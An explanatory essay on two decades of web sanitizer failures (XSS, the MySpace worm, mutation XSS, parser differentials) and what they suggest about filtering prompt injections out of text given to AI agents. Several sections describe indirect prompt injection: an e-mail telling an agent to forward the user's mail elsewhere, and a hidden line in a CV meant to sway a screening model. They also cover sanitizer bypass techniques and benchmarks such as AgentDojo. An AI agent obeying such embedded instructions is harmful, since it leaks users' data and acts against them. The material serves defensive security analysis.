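# What two decades of web sanitizer failures predict for filtering instructions out of natural language

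## What does a sanitizer do, and what do web pages and prompts have in common?

A sanitizer is a program that takes untrusted text, removes or rewrites the parts that could do harm, and passes on the rest. Websites have used sanitizers since the early 2000s to keep malicious scripts out of comments, forum posts and messages. More recently, developers of AI agents have begun to build sanitizers for ordinary prose, which strip hidden instructions from web pages, e-mails and documents before a language model reads them. Security researchers have documented the failures of web sanitizers in detail, and that record may help predict how well the newer tools will work, to the extent that the two problems are alike.

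### How a browser reads a page

HTML, the language of web pages, puts three kinds of content into one string of characters: the text that people read, the markup that sets its structure and look, and script, the program code that the browser runs. Only punctuation separates them. An angle bracket opens a tag, such as `<b>`, which makes the words after it bold, or `<script>`, which makes the browser run them as code.

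The browser parses this string, which means turning it into a tree of elements. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the standard that browser makers follow, divides parsing into two stages. Tokenization cuts the stream of characters into tags and stretches of text, and tree construction then gives each of them a place in the document. A paragraph with one bold word becomes a paragraph element that holds text, a bold element with the word inside it, and more text. Serializing turns the tree back into a string. Many sanitizers parse the untrusted text, delete branches of the tree, and serialize what remains.

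The HTML standard defines how to parse malformed pages as well as correct ones, and some of the results are odd. If an author puts a bold tag directly inside a table, where HTML does not allow one, the parser moves the bold element in front of the table, so the tree no longer matches the order of the string. WHATWG warns that serializing a tree and parsing it again may produce a different tree, and that attackers can exploit the difference.

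### Cross-site scripting

When a news site prints readers' comments under an article, its server pastes each comment into a template for the page. A comment in plain words does no harm, but a reader can also type a script tag followed by code. Each visitor's browser parses the finished page as one string, and nothing in that string marks the tag and code as the reader's rather than the site's. The browser therefore builds a script element and runs the code on the visitor's machine.

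This is cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attack in which text supplied by a stranger runs as script inside someone else's web page. Browsers keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which lets a script reach only the resources of the site on which it runs. An injected script is serious because it runs on the attacked site and so has that site's access. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the most common use as stealing private information from cookies, such as the session data a site uses to recognize a logged-in user. If the victim is an administrator, the script can act with an administrator's rights.

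OWASP's *Types of XSS*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, describes three forms:

- In reflected XSS, the server copies part of a request, such as a search term, straight into the page that it sends back.
- In stored XSS, the server saves the hostile text, for instance as a forum post, and later serves it to other visitors.
- In DOM-based XSS, which Amit Klein defined in 2005, script that already belongs to the page handles hostile data unsafely inside the browser, so the attack can work even though the server's response has not changed.

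The comment under the news article is an example of stored XSS. The forms of XSS overlap, and since 2012 researchers have also sorted cases by whether server or browser code makes the unsafe insertion. According to Mozilla's February 2026 post *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, XSS has ranked among the top three web vulnerabilities for nearly a decade.

### Encoding and sanitizing

The simplest defense is encoding, or escaping, which replaces the characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that stand for them, so that nothing in the stranger's text counts as markup. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists five such characters: the ampersand, the two angle brackets, and the double and single quotation marks. An opening angle bracket becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an angle bracket without opening a tag.

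Encoding preserves everything the writer typed. A filter that deletes angle brackets would ruin the heart emoticon, `<3`, which is MITRE's example, and it would also ruin inequalities on a mathematics forum. MITRE calls proper encoding the most effective solution to XSS. Encoding treats every comment the same way, so nobody has to decide which comments are hostile. But the developer must know where on the page the text will go, because browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, style rules and web addresses differently. In a few places, such as directly inside a script, encoding is not enough.

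Now suppose that the comment box allows bold type. A reader submits this:

`I <b>really</b> liked this`

Encoding turns it into this:

`I &lt;b&gt;really&lt;/b&gt; liked this`

The page is now safe, but other readers see the tags on the screen instead of a bold word. OWASP therefore recommends a sanitizer when users write their own HTML, and names DOMPurify, a widely used one. The sanitizer has to keep the bold tag and remove the script tag. It also has to catch script in less obvious places, such as an attribute that runs code when someone clicks on an image, or a link whose address is itself code. Mozilla gives an example from the sanitizer built into Firefox 148. It takes a heading that contains a few words and an image with such a click attribute, and returns the heading and the words without the image.

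Someone has to list either what the sanitizer removes (a denylist) or what it keeps (an allowlist). Either way, some markup gets through, and the page is safe only if the browser handles it as the sanitizer's developers expected. OWASP therefore warns that a site can undo the protection by changing the text after sanitizing it, or by using a library that alters it on its way to the page. Developers must also keep updating the sanitizer, because browsers change and researchers regularly find new ways around it.

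### How a language model receives its text

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word, and it produces its answer one token at a time. In a chat product, the model receives standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), the user's request, and the conversation so far. A programmer handles these as separate messages, but a template joins them into one sequence for the model and adds control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and software for running them, explains that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens." The markers are a convention that the model learns in training. Two models built on the same base can use different markers, and either would do much worse with the other's.

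Documents that the model fetches go into the same sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a single continuous stream that holds system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. The markers are also supposed to indicate rank. The developer's text should outrank the user's, and the model may use a fetched web page to inform its answer but should not follow instructions in it. How far models respect that ranking is an empirical question.

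### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, a language model receives text as data and follows it as an instruction. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published the examples that led to the name. In these examples, Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to write something else instead, and the model followed it. When Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks, the model still followed the instruction.

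The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack on programs that assemble database commands in the same way, so that a carefully chosen user name can change the command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that a competent engineer knew how to beat XSS and SQL injection but not prompt injection. In April 2023 Willison added that an equivalent of the parameterized query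 looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures.

In 2022 the usual result was a silly or embarrassing reply. AI agents can do more harm because they are language models connected to tools, such as e-mail or a browser, with which they can act. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's e-mail. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns ten messages, and their text joins the sequence after the user's request. One message, from a stranger, includes a paragraph telling the agent to forward the user's other mail to an outside address. If the model follows that paragraph, the agent already has the means to carry it out. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the damage is then an action, such as leaking a record or making a bank transfer, rather than just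 a bad sentence from a chatbot.

The stranger in this example never interacted with the agent directly, so security engineers call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV so that the employer's screening model will approve the CV.

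### How researchers score a defense

Tests of agents and their defenses mostly report the same few numbers, many of them from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates workplaces in which an agent handles e-mail, bank payments, travel bookings or team chat. It has 97 user tasks and a set of attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code from the user's mail. Each test case pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same workplace and plants the injected text somewhere the agent will look. The first version had 629 such pairs. After the agent runs, a short program checks the simulated workplace to see whether the money moved or the mail went out. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a second language model as the judge because a good injection might fool that model too.

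The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. *SecOPD*, a defense paper from August 2026, still reports these three numbers, on a later version of the benchmark with 949 pairs. Under its definitions, one run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack, since an agent can finish the summary and also forward the mail. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack more strictly, counting a task only if the agent completes it with no harmful side effects.

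Neither number means much alone, because a sanitizer that deleted every incoming e-mail would reduce the attack success rate to zero but leave the agent with nothing to summarize.

### Untrusted text, sanitizer, consumer

The comment box and the e-mail agent both receive untrusted text. A sanitizer removes or rewrites part of it, and a consumer interprets the result. The consumer is the browser on the web and the language model in an agent. *PISanitizer* (2025) defines prompt sanitization as removing potentially injected tokens from a text before the main model receives it. The company that runs an application can sanitize text for all its users, or one person can sanitize a downloaded page before asking a model to summarize it.

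MITRE's catalogue also treats the two problems as related. Its titles for XSS and for prompt injection (*CWE-1427*) both begin with "Improper Neutralization of Input". *CWE-1427* recommends sanitizing input so that it contains no misleading or dangerous characters, and rates the effectiveness of this as "High". That rating is hard to believe, because the entry cites no measurement for it and notes that attackers can write their instructions in plain human language, which uses the same characters as every other sentence. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

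The catalogue's own example of a repair is sounder, but it covers an easier case. A program asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries, and the repaired version accepts only input in the exact form of an entry number. That works for any field with a narrow format. An e-mail has no such format, and the agent cannot do its job unless the model takes in what the message says. The e-mail agent is therefore like the comment box that allows bold type, because some of the stranger's text has to keep its effect. Websites could at least fall back on encoding wherever plain text was enough. Narisetty and colleagues list the fixes that ended or contained earlier attacks of this family. They include output encoding among the fixes for XSS and write "open" beside prompt injection.

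When a sanitizer passes a piece of text as harmless, it is in effect predicting what another program will do with it. On the web, such predictions have often been wrong. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 HTML sanitizers in five programming languages and found that they commonly parsed markup differently from browsers. Automatically generated awkward markup got past nine of the 11. Those sanitizers had a public standard to work from that specifies how a browser should parse even a malformed page, but language models have no equivalent. MITRE advises developers to run the same test several times, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt, and to repeat the tests whenever the model or its weights change.

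## Why did web sanitizers move from forbidden lists to permitted lists?

In February 2000, *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* gave the first broad public warning about cross-site scripting (XSS). The CERT Coordination Center, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, issued it jointly with four US government bodies. According to the advisory, discussion sites had long guarded against members who posted script for other members to run, but many other sites had overlooked reflected XSS, in which a visitor clicks on an attacker's link and so sends the script to the site. Nobody had yet reported such an attack to CERT. Users could protect themselves by switching off scripting in their browsers, but only website developers could fix the problem.

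CERT already preferred allowlists to denylists (older texts call them whitelists and blacklists). The advisory warned that removing dangerous characters would leave some risks unaddressed. A companion guide, the CERT Coordination Center's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, explained that it was unclear which other characters, or combinations of them, might be dangerous, so it told developers to allow only characters they knew to be safe. For example, a form field for a person's age can be limited to the digits 0 to 9.

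The guide's own sample code was less strict. The C++ and JavaScript samples used denylists, and only the Perl sample showed both approaches. A developer who copied the JavaScript got a function that deleted ten characters and let everything else through.

An allowlist of characters suits an age field, but it is no use to a site whose members want to write HTML.

### The MySpace worm

MySpace was such a site. In 2005 its more than 32 million users could decorate their profile pages with their own markup. On 4 October one of them, Samy Kamkar, put a script into a profile. When a logged-in member viewed the page, the script ran in that member's browser, added Kamkar as a friend and hero, and copied itself into the member's profile, where it could run again for the next visitor.

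Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, reports that the MySpace worm altered over a million profiles in its first 24 hours. Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in 2001, infected about 359,000 computers in the same time. Grossman's company sold website security, and the comparison somewhat overstates the MySpace worm's severity, because it ran only inside browsers, while Code Red took over whole machines. But there is little doubt about the size of the outbreak, since *Spectator*, a 2008 paper on detecting such worms, also gives a figure of close to a million users. MySpace had to shut down the site to stop the spread.

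MySpace checked members' HTML against a list of forbidden words. According to Kamkar's own account, *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*, the site seemed to accept only links, images and a few other tags. It blocked script tags, attributes that run code when someone clicks, and links whose address is code. But members could write style rules, which set a page's colors and layout, and some browsers of the time, including Internet Explorer, ran script inside them. OWASP explains that the worm got around the list by splitting words into fragments and by using one word that should have been on the list but wasn't.

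MySpace apparently had an allowlist for tags, or something close to one, but the worm got in through the style rules, where the site relied on a denylist.

### Why a denylist has to be complete

A denylist is safe only if it covers every construct that can run script in any visitor's browser, whereas an allowlist is safe as long as everything on it is harmless, even if it leaves out many other harmless constructs.

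A developer can check an allowlist by reviewing each permitted item. Checking a denylist would require a complete list of dangerous items, which nobody has because the list depends on the quirks of every browser and grows whenever browser makers add a feature. The documentation of HTML Purifier, an allowlist sanitizer, criticizes its competitors' denylists for ignoring new tags, new attributes and odd browser behavior.

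Developers also learn about mistakes in an allowlist from user complaints rather than attacks. When the list lacks a harmless tag, users complain that their formatting has disappeared, and the developer adds the tag. With a denylist that lacks a dangerous tag, the site works normally until someone attacks it.

### Sanitizers that developers write by hand

Many developers kept writing denylists anyway. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (2022), by Klein, Barber and colleagues, is the first large-scale study of sanitizers that run in the browser. They modified Firefox to mark any text an attacker could control, such as part of a page's address, and to record each operation on that text until it reached a point where the browser would treat it as markup or code. In April and May 2021 they ran this browser on the 20,000 most popular websites, following up to 100 links from each front page.

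They found such routes from an attacker's text to markup or code on 3,787 domains, and sanitizers on 1,415 of those domains. Removing duplicates left 817 sanitizers, of which their software could analyze 705. For each one, it computed the set of all strings the sanitizer could output. They counted a sanitizer as insecure if that set contained a string that would run script where the page inserted it. By this test, 88 of the 705 sanitizers (12.5%) were insecure.

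Klein and colleagues then tried real attacks with a harmless payload. They could no longer test ten of the 88 sanitizers, but they bypassed 40 of the other 78 (51.3%) and ran script. The affected sites included banks, retailers and news organizations.

The 12.5% may overstate the danger because Klein and colleagues turned off a browser feature that blocks some of these attacks by encoding special characters in web addresses. It may also understate the danger because they judged each sanitizer only where the site used it, and most would be unsafe elsewhere. Only 18% of the sanitizers for text inside an HTML attribute handled all the characters that OWASP recommends handling.

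The insecure code contained several kinds of mistake:

- One sanitizer removed the tags for scripts, images and links, but not frames, input fields or audio players, which can also carry code.
- One deleted the word `alert`, the command that researchers use to open a harmless pop-up box when they demonstrate XSS. A real attacker doesn't need it.
- Some deleted forbidden tags in a single pass. The deletion could then join the fragments on either side into a new forbidden tag, which the sanitizer never checked.
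- Some used JavaScript's replace function without realizing that, by default, it changes only the first match.
- Some encoded angle brackets in text that the page then placed inside a quoted attribute, where an attacker needs only a quotation mark to break out.

Incomplete lists account for only part of this. Much of the trouble came from editing HTML as a string of characters without working out which characters belonged to tags and which to text. The study did not compare denylists with allowlists, though. Its software could not model code that called the browser's own HTML parser, so the results provide little evidence about sanitizers that parse HTML into a tree.

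Developers should probably avoid writing their own sanitizers. Among domains that used a sanitizer from their own site, 9.9% had an insecure one, compared with 4.7% of domains that used a sanitizer from another site.

### How an allowlist sanitizer works

Suppose that a reader submits the following comment, with two tags left unclosed and some code in the place of the dots:

`<p onclick="...">See <b>this <a href="https://example.org">page</a>`

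An allowlist sanitizer handles it in four steps.

1. It parses the string. The resulting tree has a paragraph element at the top, with an `onclick` attribute. The paragraph contains the word "See" and a bold element, and the bold element contains the word "this" and a link.
2. It walks through the tree and looks up each element on the list. Here the paragraph, the bold element and the link are all permitted. It would remove any other element, either with the text inside or leaving that text in place, depending on the element and the settings.
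3. It looks up the attributes of the elements that remain. `onclick` is not on the list, so it goes. The sanitizer doesn't need to know that `onclick` runs code. `href` is on the list, but its value could still be dangerous, so the sanitizer also checks that the address begins with a permitted scheme such as `https`.
4. It serializes the tree into a new string:

`<p>See <b>this <a href="https://example.org">page</a></b></p>`

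The sanitizer writes all the markup in the output itself and closes any open tags. Edward Yang, the developer of HTML Purifier, argued in *The HTML purification manifesto* (ezyang, 2010) that this eliminates a whole group of attacks, because so many known attacks used malformed HTML to confuse string-based filters.

Yang's second rule was to check everything against an allowlist, including the contents of attributes. Web addresses and style rules have their own grammars, so a sanitizer should parse those too. Even a plain number needs a limit, because an image with an enormous declared width and height could once crash a Windows computer. A filter of this kind would have closed the gap in MySpace's defenses, though it would have required much more work. Yang conceded that a filter for only bold and italic type could skip most of that work, but suspected that users would always ask for more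 features.

### Four allowlist sanitizers

HTML Purifier, written in PHP, was an early example of the full approach. Shiflett (2007), in *HTML Purifier*, announced version 2.0 in June 2007. HTML Purifier removes whatever is not on its permitted list, replaces outdated tags with modern equivalents, checks that elements are nested as the HTML standard requires, and validates attributes against their own specifications. This rewriting is slow, and the tool's documentation recommends a much smaller set of markup for ordinary blog comments.

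Arshan Dabirsiaghi created AntiSamy, a Java library named after the MySpace worm, as an OWASP project. InfoQ (2007) reported its first release that December. The library keeps its allowlist in a separate policy file, so a site can change what it permits without changing the program. OWASP supplied ready-made policies modeled on what sites such as eBay and MySpace let their users write. The library returns the clean HTML and a list of error messages.

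Google's Caja, which dates from 2008, used an allowlist for HTML. It also rewrote untrusted JavaScript so that the script could run inside another site's page with only the powers that site gave it. This made Caja useful for small third-party applications as well as for comments.

HTML Purifier and AntiSamy run on the website's server, but the server sometimes cannot read the text. In encrypted webmail, for instance, a message becomes readable only in the recipient's browser. *DOMPurify* (Heiderich, Späth and Schwenk, 2017) therefore describes a sanitizer written in JavaScript that runs in the browser. It has the browser parse the untrusted text into a separate, inactive document, so it doesn't have to imitate the browser's parsing. It then removes whatever is not on the permitted list and by default returns a string.

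DOMPurify's permitted list was long for its time, with 206 elements and 295 attributes, including those for vector drawings and mathematical formulas. Heiderich and colleagues thought that most filters removed too much. To test their own, they ran it on 1,413 marketing e-mails and compared pictures of each message before and after. More than 80% looked identical, and in the rest, text had shifted position. Cleaning a message took 55 milliseconds on average.

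Even an allowlist can contain an error. WHATWG had published a list of supposedly safe elements and attributes, and the web framework AngularJS used it in a sanitizer. WHATWG had not tested every combination the list permitted, and Heiderich and colleagues found some that could run script.

A sanitizer that runs inside the page faces a further problem, which Heiderich and colleagues call DOM clobbering. Browsers let scripts refer to some elements by name, so an attacker can replace a function the sanitizer relies on by giving an element the same name. The markup contains no script, so an ordinary filter would let it through. DOMPurify checks that the functions it uses are the real ones and returns an empty string if they are not.

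### Does the browser see the same tree?

With an allowlist, a developer no longer has to know every attack in advance. But the sanitizer checks a tree and then usually outputs a string. The browser parses that string into its own tree, and the check is useful only if the two trees match.

CERT's guide described two ways a browser can treat characters as markup when the server does not expect it. Browsers try to correct faulty HTML, so they sometimes treat a character as markup when the standard does not. A server and a browser can also use different character encodings, the tables that assign bytes to letters and symbols, so the server cannot determine which bytes the browser will read as an angle bracket.

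Yang at first believed that standards-compliant output would be enough, but later found that browsers sometimes ignored the standards. The manifesto's third rule is therefore to output only what all browsers understand. To find out what they all understood, Yang relied on the bug lists that web developers had compiled while trying to get their pages to display properly.

DOMPurify avoids part of the problem by using the browser's own parser, but developers who run it on a server need a substitute. Its documentation recommends jsdom and warns that older versions of jsdom have bugs that lead to XSS even if DOMPurify makes no mistake. Even in the browser, the page usually has the browser parse DOMPurify's output a second time, and WHATWG warns that the second tree may differ from the first.

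## How can markup that passed the sanitizer become script afterwards?

In mutation XSS (mXSS), markup is harmless when the sanitizer checks it and becomes script when a browser parses it again. A filter that searches the attacker's text for script finds none, because the script appears only after a program rearranges the text.

### Browsers repair what they parse

Take a web author who puts a `div`, a plain block of text, inside a table but outside any of its cells:

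`<table><div>Prices</div><tr><td>12</td></tr></table>`

The browser moves the div out in front of the table, as it would a misplaced bold tag. It also adds a `tbody` element, which belongs around the rows of a table and which the author left out. A script that asks the browser for the markup now gets this string:

`<div>Prices</div><table><tbody><tr><td>12</td></tr></tbody></table>`

David Klein and Martin Johns use a similar table in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, which traces such repairs to the wish to display even faulty pages. Browser makers can't simply drop the repairs now because too many websites depend on them.

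In this example, one pass completes the repair. If the browser parses the second string, it builds the same tree and moves nothing.

### The round-trip condition

Let *t* be the tree that remains after cleaning. The sanitizer serializes *t*, the browser parses the resulting string, and the condition for safety is:

`parse(serialize(t)) = t`

"Parse" here means parsing by the visitor's browser, at the point on the page where the text is inserted. The condition is stricter than safety requires, because the two trees can differ in harmless ways. For example, a preformatted block that starts with a line break loses that break on the second parse. But the sanitizer has checked only *t*, so any differences in the second tree are unchecked.

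Frederik Braun, who worked on a sanitizer built into the browser, points out that developers easily overlook the second parse. A developer who uses DOMPurify typically writes two lines, one to sanitize the text and one to put the result on the page. The second line makes the browser parse the text again, this time in the context of the element that will contain it. Braun originally wanted the built-in sanitizer to return a string, as DOMPurify does, but that version never shipped, essentially because of mXSS.

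### Why using the same parser is not enough

DOMPurify has the browser do both parses, which might seem to guarantee that the trees match. But an HTML parser can build trees that it will not build again from their own serialized form. WHATWG gives an example with links, which HTML does not allow inside one another:

`<a><table><a>`

The first tag opens a link, and the table begins inside it. The second link may not stand directly in a table, so the parser moves it in front of the table, which puts it inside the first link. The tree now has a link within a link. Serialized, it looks like this:

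`<a><a></a><table></table></a>`

When the browser parses this string, the second link follows the first with no table in between, so the parser follows its usual rule and closes the first link before opening the second. The second tree has the two links and the table side by side.

The change to the links is harmless. WHATWG's other example is a form inside a form, where an input field belongs to the inner form after the first parse and to the outer form after the second. Such changes matter for security because the meaning of text in HTML depends on the elements around it. Web pages can embed two other languages, SVG for drawings and MathML for formulas, which share much of HTML's syntax and some of its tag names but follow different rules. Some elements can hold only text in HTML but can hold other elements in SVG or MathML. If such an element is HTML after the first parse and MathML after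 the second, its text can become markup.

In 2020, DOMPurify had a flaw that let markup become script after it had passed the sanitizer. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package*, a list of the tool's known flaws, gives the cause as nested forms that did not stay the same when the markup was serialized and parsed again, which let part of the tree change from HTML to MathML.

### Browsers that undid the encoding

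In 2006 a user reported the first known case of mXSS as a problem with a browser's print preview, not as a security flaw. Yosuke Hasegawa analyzed the bug in 2007. It involved `innerHTML`, a property that scripts use to read or replace the markup inside an element. When the page's markup was read through `innerHTML`, the browser sometimes left out the quotation marks around an attribute's value. If the value began with a backtick, the browser could then treat part of it as a new attribute, and some attributes run code.

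Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013) showed in *mXSS Attacks* that this apparent mistake in one browser was the first of a larger class, which affected Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. At the time, `innerHTML` had only a draft standard, and each browser family rewrote markup in its own way to save processing time. Internet Explorer 8, for example, put tag names in capitals, dropped an empty attribute, and replaced the code for a space with an actual space.

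They described seven subclasses, six of them new:

- Hasegawa's bug, in which the browser dropped quotation marks.
- A bug in which the browser copied an attribute's value, unquoted, into the name of an element it did not recognize.
- Three bugs in style rules, where authors can write a special character as a backslash code. Browsers wrote back the character itself, or a different quotation mark, so that a quoted string or attribute ended too early.
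- Two bugs with HTML's own character codes, such as `&lt;`. Browsers decoded them inside style rules, in one case on pages served as XML and in the other in embedded drawings.

In the last five cases, the attacker's text was properly encoded and the browser removed the encoding. In six of the seven subclasses, an attacker could also encode the text several times, and each reading through `innerHTML` removed one layer. A sanitizer that ran the text through a browser once to check for changes could therefore have missed the danger.

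Webmail was the worst affected. Heiderich and colleagues found mXSS flaws in almost every service they examined, including Microsoft Hotmail, Yahoo! Mail, Rediff Mail, OpenExchange and Roundcube. Most of these services did not use `innerHTML` to display a message, so opening a hostile e-mail did not run the script. But when the victim clicked "Reply", the service copied the message into the editing window through `innerHTML`, and the script ran.

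The risk to the rest of the web is harder to estimate. About a third of the 10,000 most popular sites used `innerHTML` in ways that could trigger a mutation, but a site was vulnerable only if a stranger's text passed through that code.

The services did filter incoming mail. At the time of testing, mXSS got past every sanitizer that Heiderich and colleagues analyzed, including HTML Purifier, AntiSamy, htmLawed, jSoup and kses, as well as Google's Caja. The message contained no script when it reached the filters, so they had not missed any. To catch these attacks without also deleting harmless messages, a server would have had to simulate how three browser families rewrite markup.

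Edward Yang, whose manifesto for HTML Purifier had told developers to output only what all browsers understand, co-wrote the paper. The paper rejects the belief that well-formed HTML is unambiguous, because each browser preserved only part of it when reading it back. One of Yang's repairs to HTML Purifier added a space to the end of certain attribute values, which made the browser keep the quotation marks. Most of the others added entries to an internal list of forbidden character combinations. The allowlist sanitizer now had a small denylist, with the usual drawback that it covered only mutations someone had already found.

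The more lasting repairs were in the browsers, whose makers fixed several of the bugs after reports from the researchers.

### Sanitizers that parse differently from browsers

A sanitizer that runs on a server has no access to the visitor's browser, so it needs its own HTML parser. A parsing differential occurs when the sanitizer's parser and the browser interpret the same input differently. This is dangerous when the sanitizer treats a passage as text but the browser treats it as markup. The sanitizer copies the passage to its output because text is harmless, and the browser then runs any script in it.

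Klein and Johns measured how often this happens. They first picked 47 elements from the HTML standard that have complicated parsing rules, such as being allowed only in certain places or only once. Then they wrote a generator, MutaGen, that starts with one of three simple pieces of markup that run script and that every sanitizer should recognize. MutaGen applies up to 25 random changes around the starting piece, such as adding an opening tag or enclosing everything in an attribute.

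They generated 12 million different fragments in this way and ran each through 11 sanitizers written in JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby and the .NET languages. Each sanitizer ran with its default settings and, where possible, with relaxed settings that permitted all the elements MutaGen used. Whenever the output still contained the call that would reveal a running script, they loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, Safari's engine. They loaded it both as part of a whole document and as a fragment inserted into an existing page, because browsers parse the two differently. The run took 14.5 days on a 64-core server.

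| Sanitizer | Language | Fragments that ran script, default settings | Fragments that ran script, relaxed settings | Similarity to Chrome's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google-caja-sanitizer | JavaScript | 5,354 | not adjustable | 0.50 |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | .NET | 5,080 | 34,384 | 0.15 |
| sanitizer | JavaScript | 4,971 | not adjustable | 0.36 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | PHP | 4,754 | 52,214 | 0.52 |
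| DOMPurify with jsdom 19 | JavaScript | 31 | 154 | 0.88 |
| AntiSamy | Java | 7 | 2,116 | 0.58 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 22 | JavaScript | 0 | 341 | 0.87 |
| JSoup | Java | 0 | 13,265 | 0.51 |
| rgrove/sanitize | Ruby | 0 | 2,178 | 0.94 |
| HtmlSanitizer | .NET | 0 | 966 | 0.90 |
| sanitize-html | JavaScript | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| loofah | Ruby | 0 | not adjustable | 0.22 |

Of the nine sanitizers that let script through, six did so in their default settings. DOMPurify is one of the six only because of a bug in version 19 of jsdom, the parser it needs on a server. jsdom's developers had already fixed the bug in version 20. The relaxed settings permitted far more than a typical site would, but most of the bypasses needed only one or two elements beyond the defaults, and many sites do add elements. For example, AntiSamy's ready-made policy modeled on eBay permits one of the elements that enabled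 bypasses.

The counts are a poor measure of how easy each sanitizer is to attack, since thousands of fragments can exploit the same flaw. Klein and Johns excluded two abandoned sanitizers based on Caja and traced the remaining successful fragments to 16 separate flaws. The figures are also probably too low, because MutaGen used only three simple starting pieces and generated no style rules.

### What the parsers got wrong

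Every sanitizer had at least two parsing faults. None correctly implemented the rules for switching between HTML and embedded drawings or formulas. Three did not recognize a malformed comment ending that browsers accept, so they treated the markup after it as part of the comment.

Four of the 16 flaws came from the `noscript` element, which holds content for browsers that cannot run scripts. The parser treats its contents as text if scripting is on and as markup if scripting is off. Many HTML parsers assume that scripting is off, which makes sense for a program that collects data from web pages, but nearly every visitor to a website has scripting on. In 2019 Masato Kinugawa had used the same ambiguity to get past the sanitizer in Google's search bar. The case received wide attention, but the developers of other sanitizers evidently did not act on it.

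Klein also found a flaw of this kind outside the main test, in HotCRP, a system for submitting and reviewing research papers. Klein's talk on *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* described how the flaw could let script onto a conference's page. Many conferences share a HotCRP login, including several of the leading ones in computer security, so a script on one conference's page could have captured passwords that worked for all of them. The flaw came from a type of section that XML treats as literal text and HTML treats as a faulty comment. The Typo3 sanitizer had mishandled the same type of section.

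Better parsers would remove many of these faults, but Klein and Johns argue that a server-side sanitizer cannot be both secure and fully accurate. The correct parse tree depends on which browser the visitor uses, whether scripting is on, and where on the page the text will go, and a sanitizer on a server generally has none of this information. Browsers also differ in how they handle the same markup. Across the tests, 875,133 fragments ran script at least once, with or without sanitizing. When inserted into an existing page, 668,897 of them ran script in Chromium and 497,941 in Firefox, whose fragment parser did not follow the standard's rules for drawings and formulas. But some fragments that were harmless in Chromium ran script in Firefox, and a sanitizer that followed the standard perfectly would have let them through.

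### Sanitizers that made harmless text dangerous

Without any sanitizing, 855,290 of the 12 million fragments ran script in at least one browser. Another 19,843 ran script only after a sanitizer had processed them, so a website would have been safe from those if it had inserted them directly.

Serialization, which most developers would regard as mere formatting, can turn sanitized text into live markup. This happened when DOMPurify was used with jsdom 19. The input contained encoded markup inside a style element in a drawing, and DOMPurify correctly treated it as text and left it alone. But when jsdom serialized the tree, it decoded the text under certain conditions and did not encode it again, so the output contained live markup.

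The fix was slow to reach users because jsdom is a separate package. Updating DOMPurify did not update jsdom, and jsdom's developers had no reason to announce a security problem, since a parsing error is not a security flaw in a general-purpose parser. Klein and Johns found the vulnerable combination in projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs, which have since fixed it.

### Why two sanitizers survived

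The two survivors, sanitize-html and loofah, did not parse better than the others. To measure accuracy, Klein and Johns listed the route from the top of the tree to each endpoint, such as a piece of text or an image, in both the sanitizer's tree and the browser's. The similarity is the number of routes that the trees share, divided by the number of different routes in the two together:

`similarity = c / (n1 + n2 - c)`

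Here *n1* and *n2* are the numbers of routes in the two trees, and *c* is the number of routes they share. In the example of the misplaced div, the browser's tree has one route to the word "Prices" and one to the number 12. If a sanitizer left the div inside the table but parsed the rest correctly, its tree would share only the second route with the browser's, and the similarity would be 1 / (2 + 2 - 1), or a third.

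On this scale, sanitize-html scored 0.39 and loofah 0.22. Unlike the other sanitizers, both left encoded input encoded and also encoded whatever they had treated as text. If the parser had mistaken markup for text, the browser received it encoded and could not run it. According to Klein and Johns, the same practice would have prevented 14 of the 16 flaws.

This practice differs from the usual way of writing HTML. WHATWG's serialization rules leave text unencoded inside several elements, including styles and frames, because browsers do not decode it there. A general-purpose serializer should follow those rules, but they are risky for a sanitizer because the browser may place the text in a different element than the sanitizer did. The developers of rgrove/sanitize, which had the most accurate parser in the test, responded to the findings by making it always encode text.

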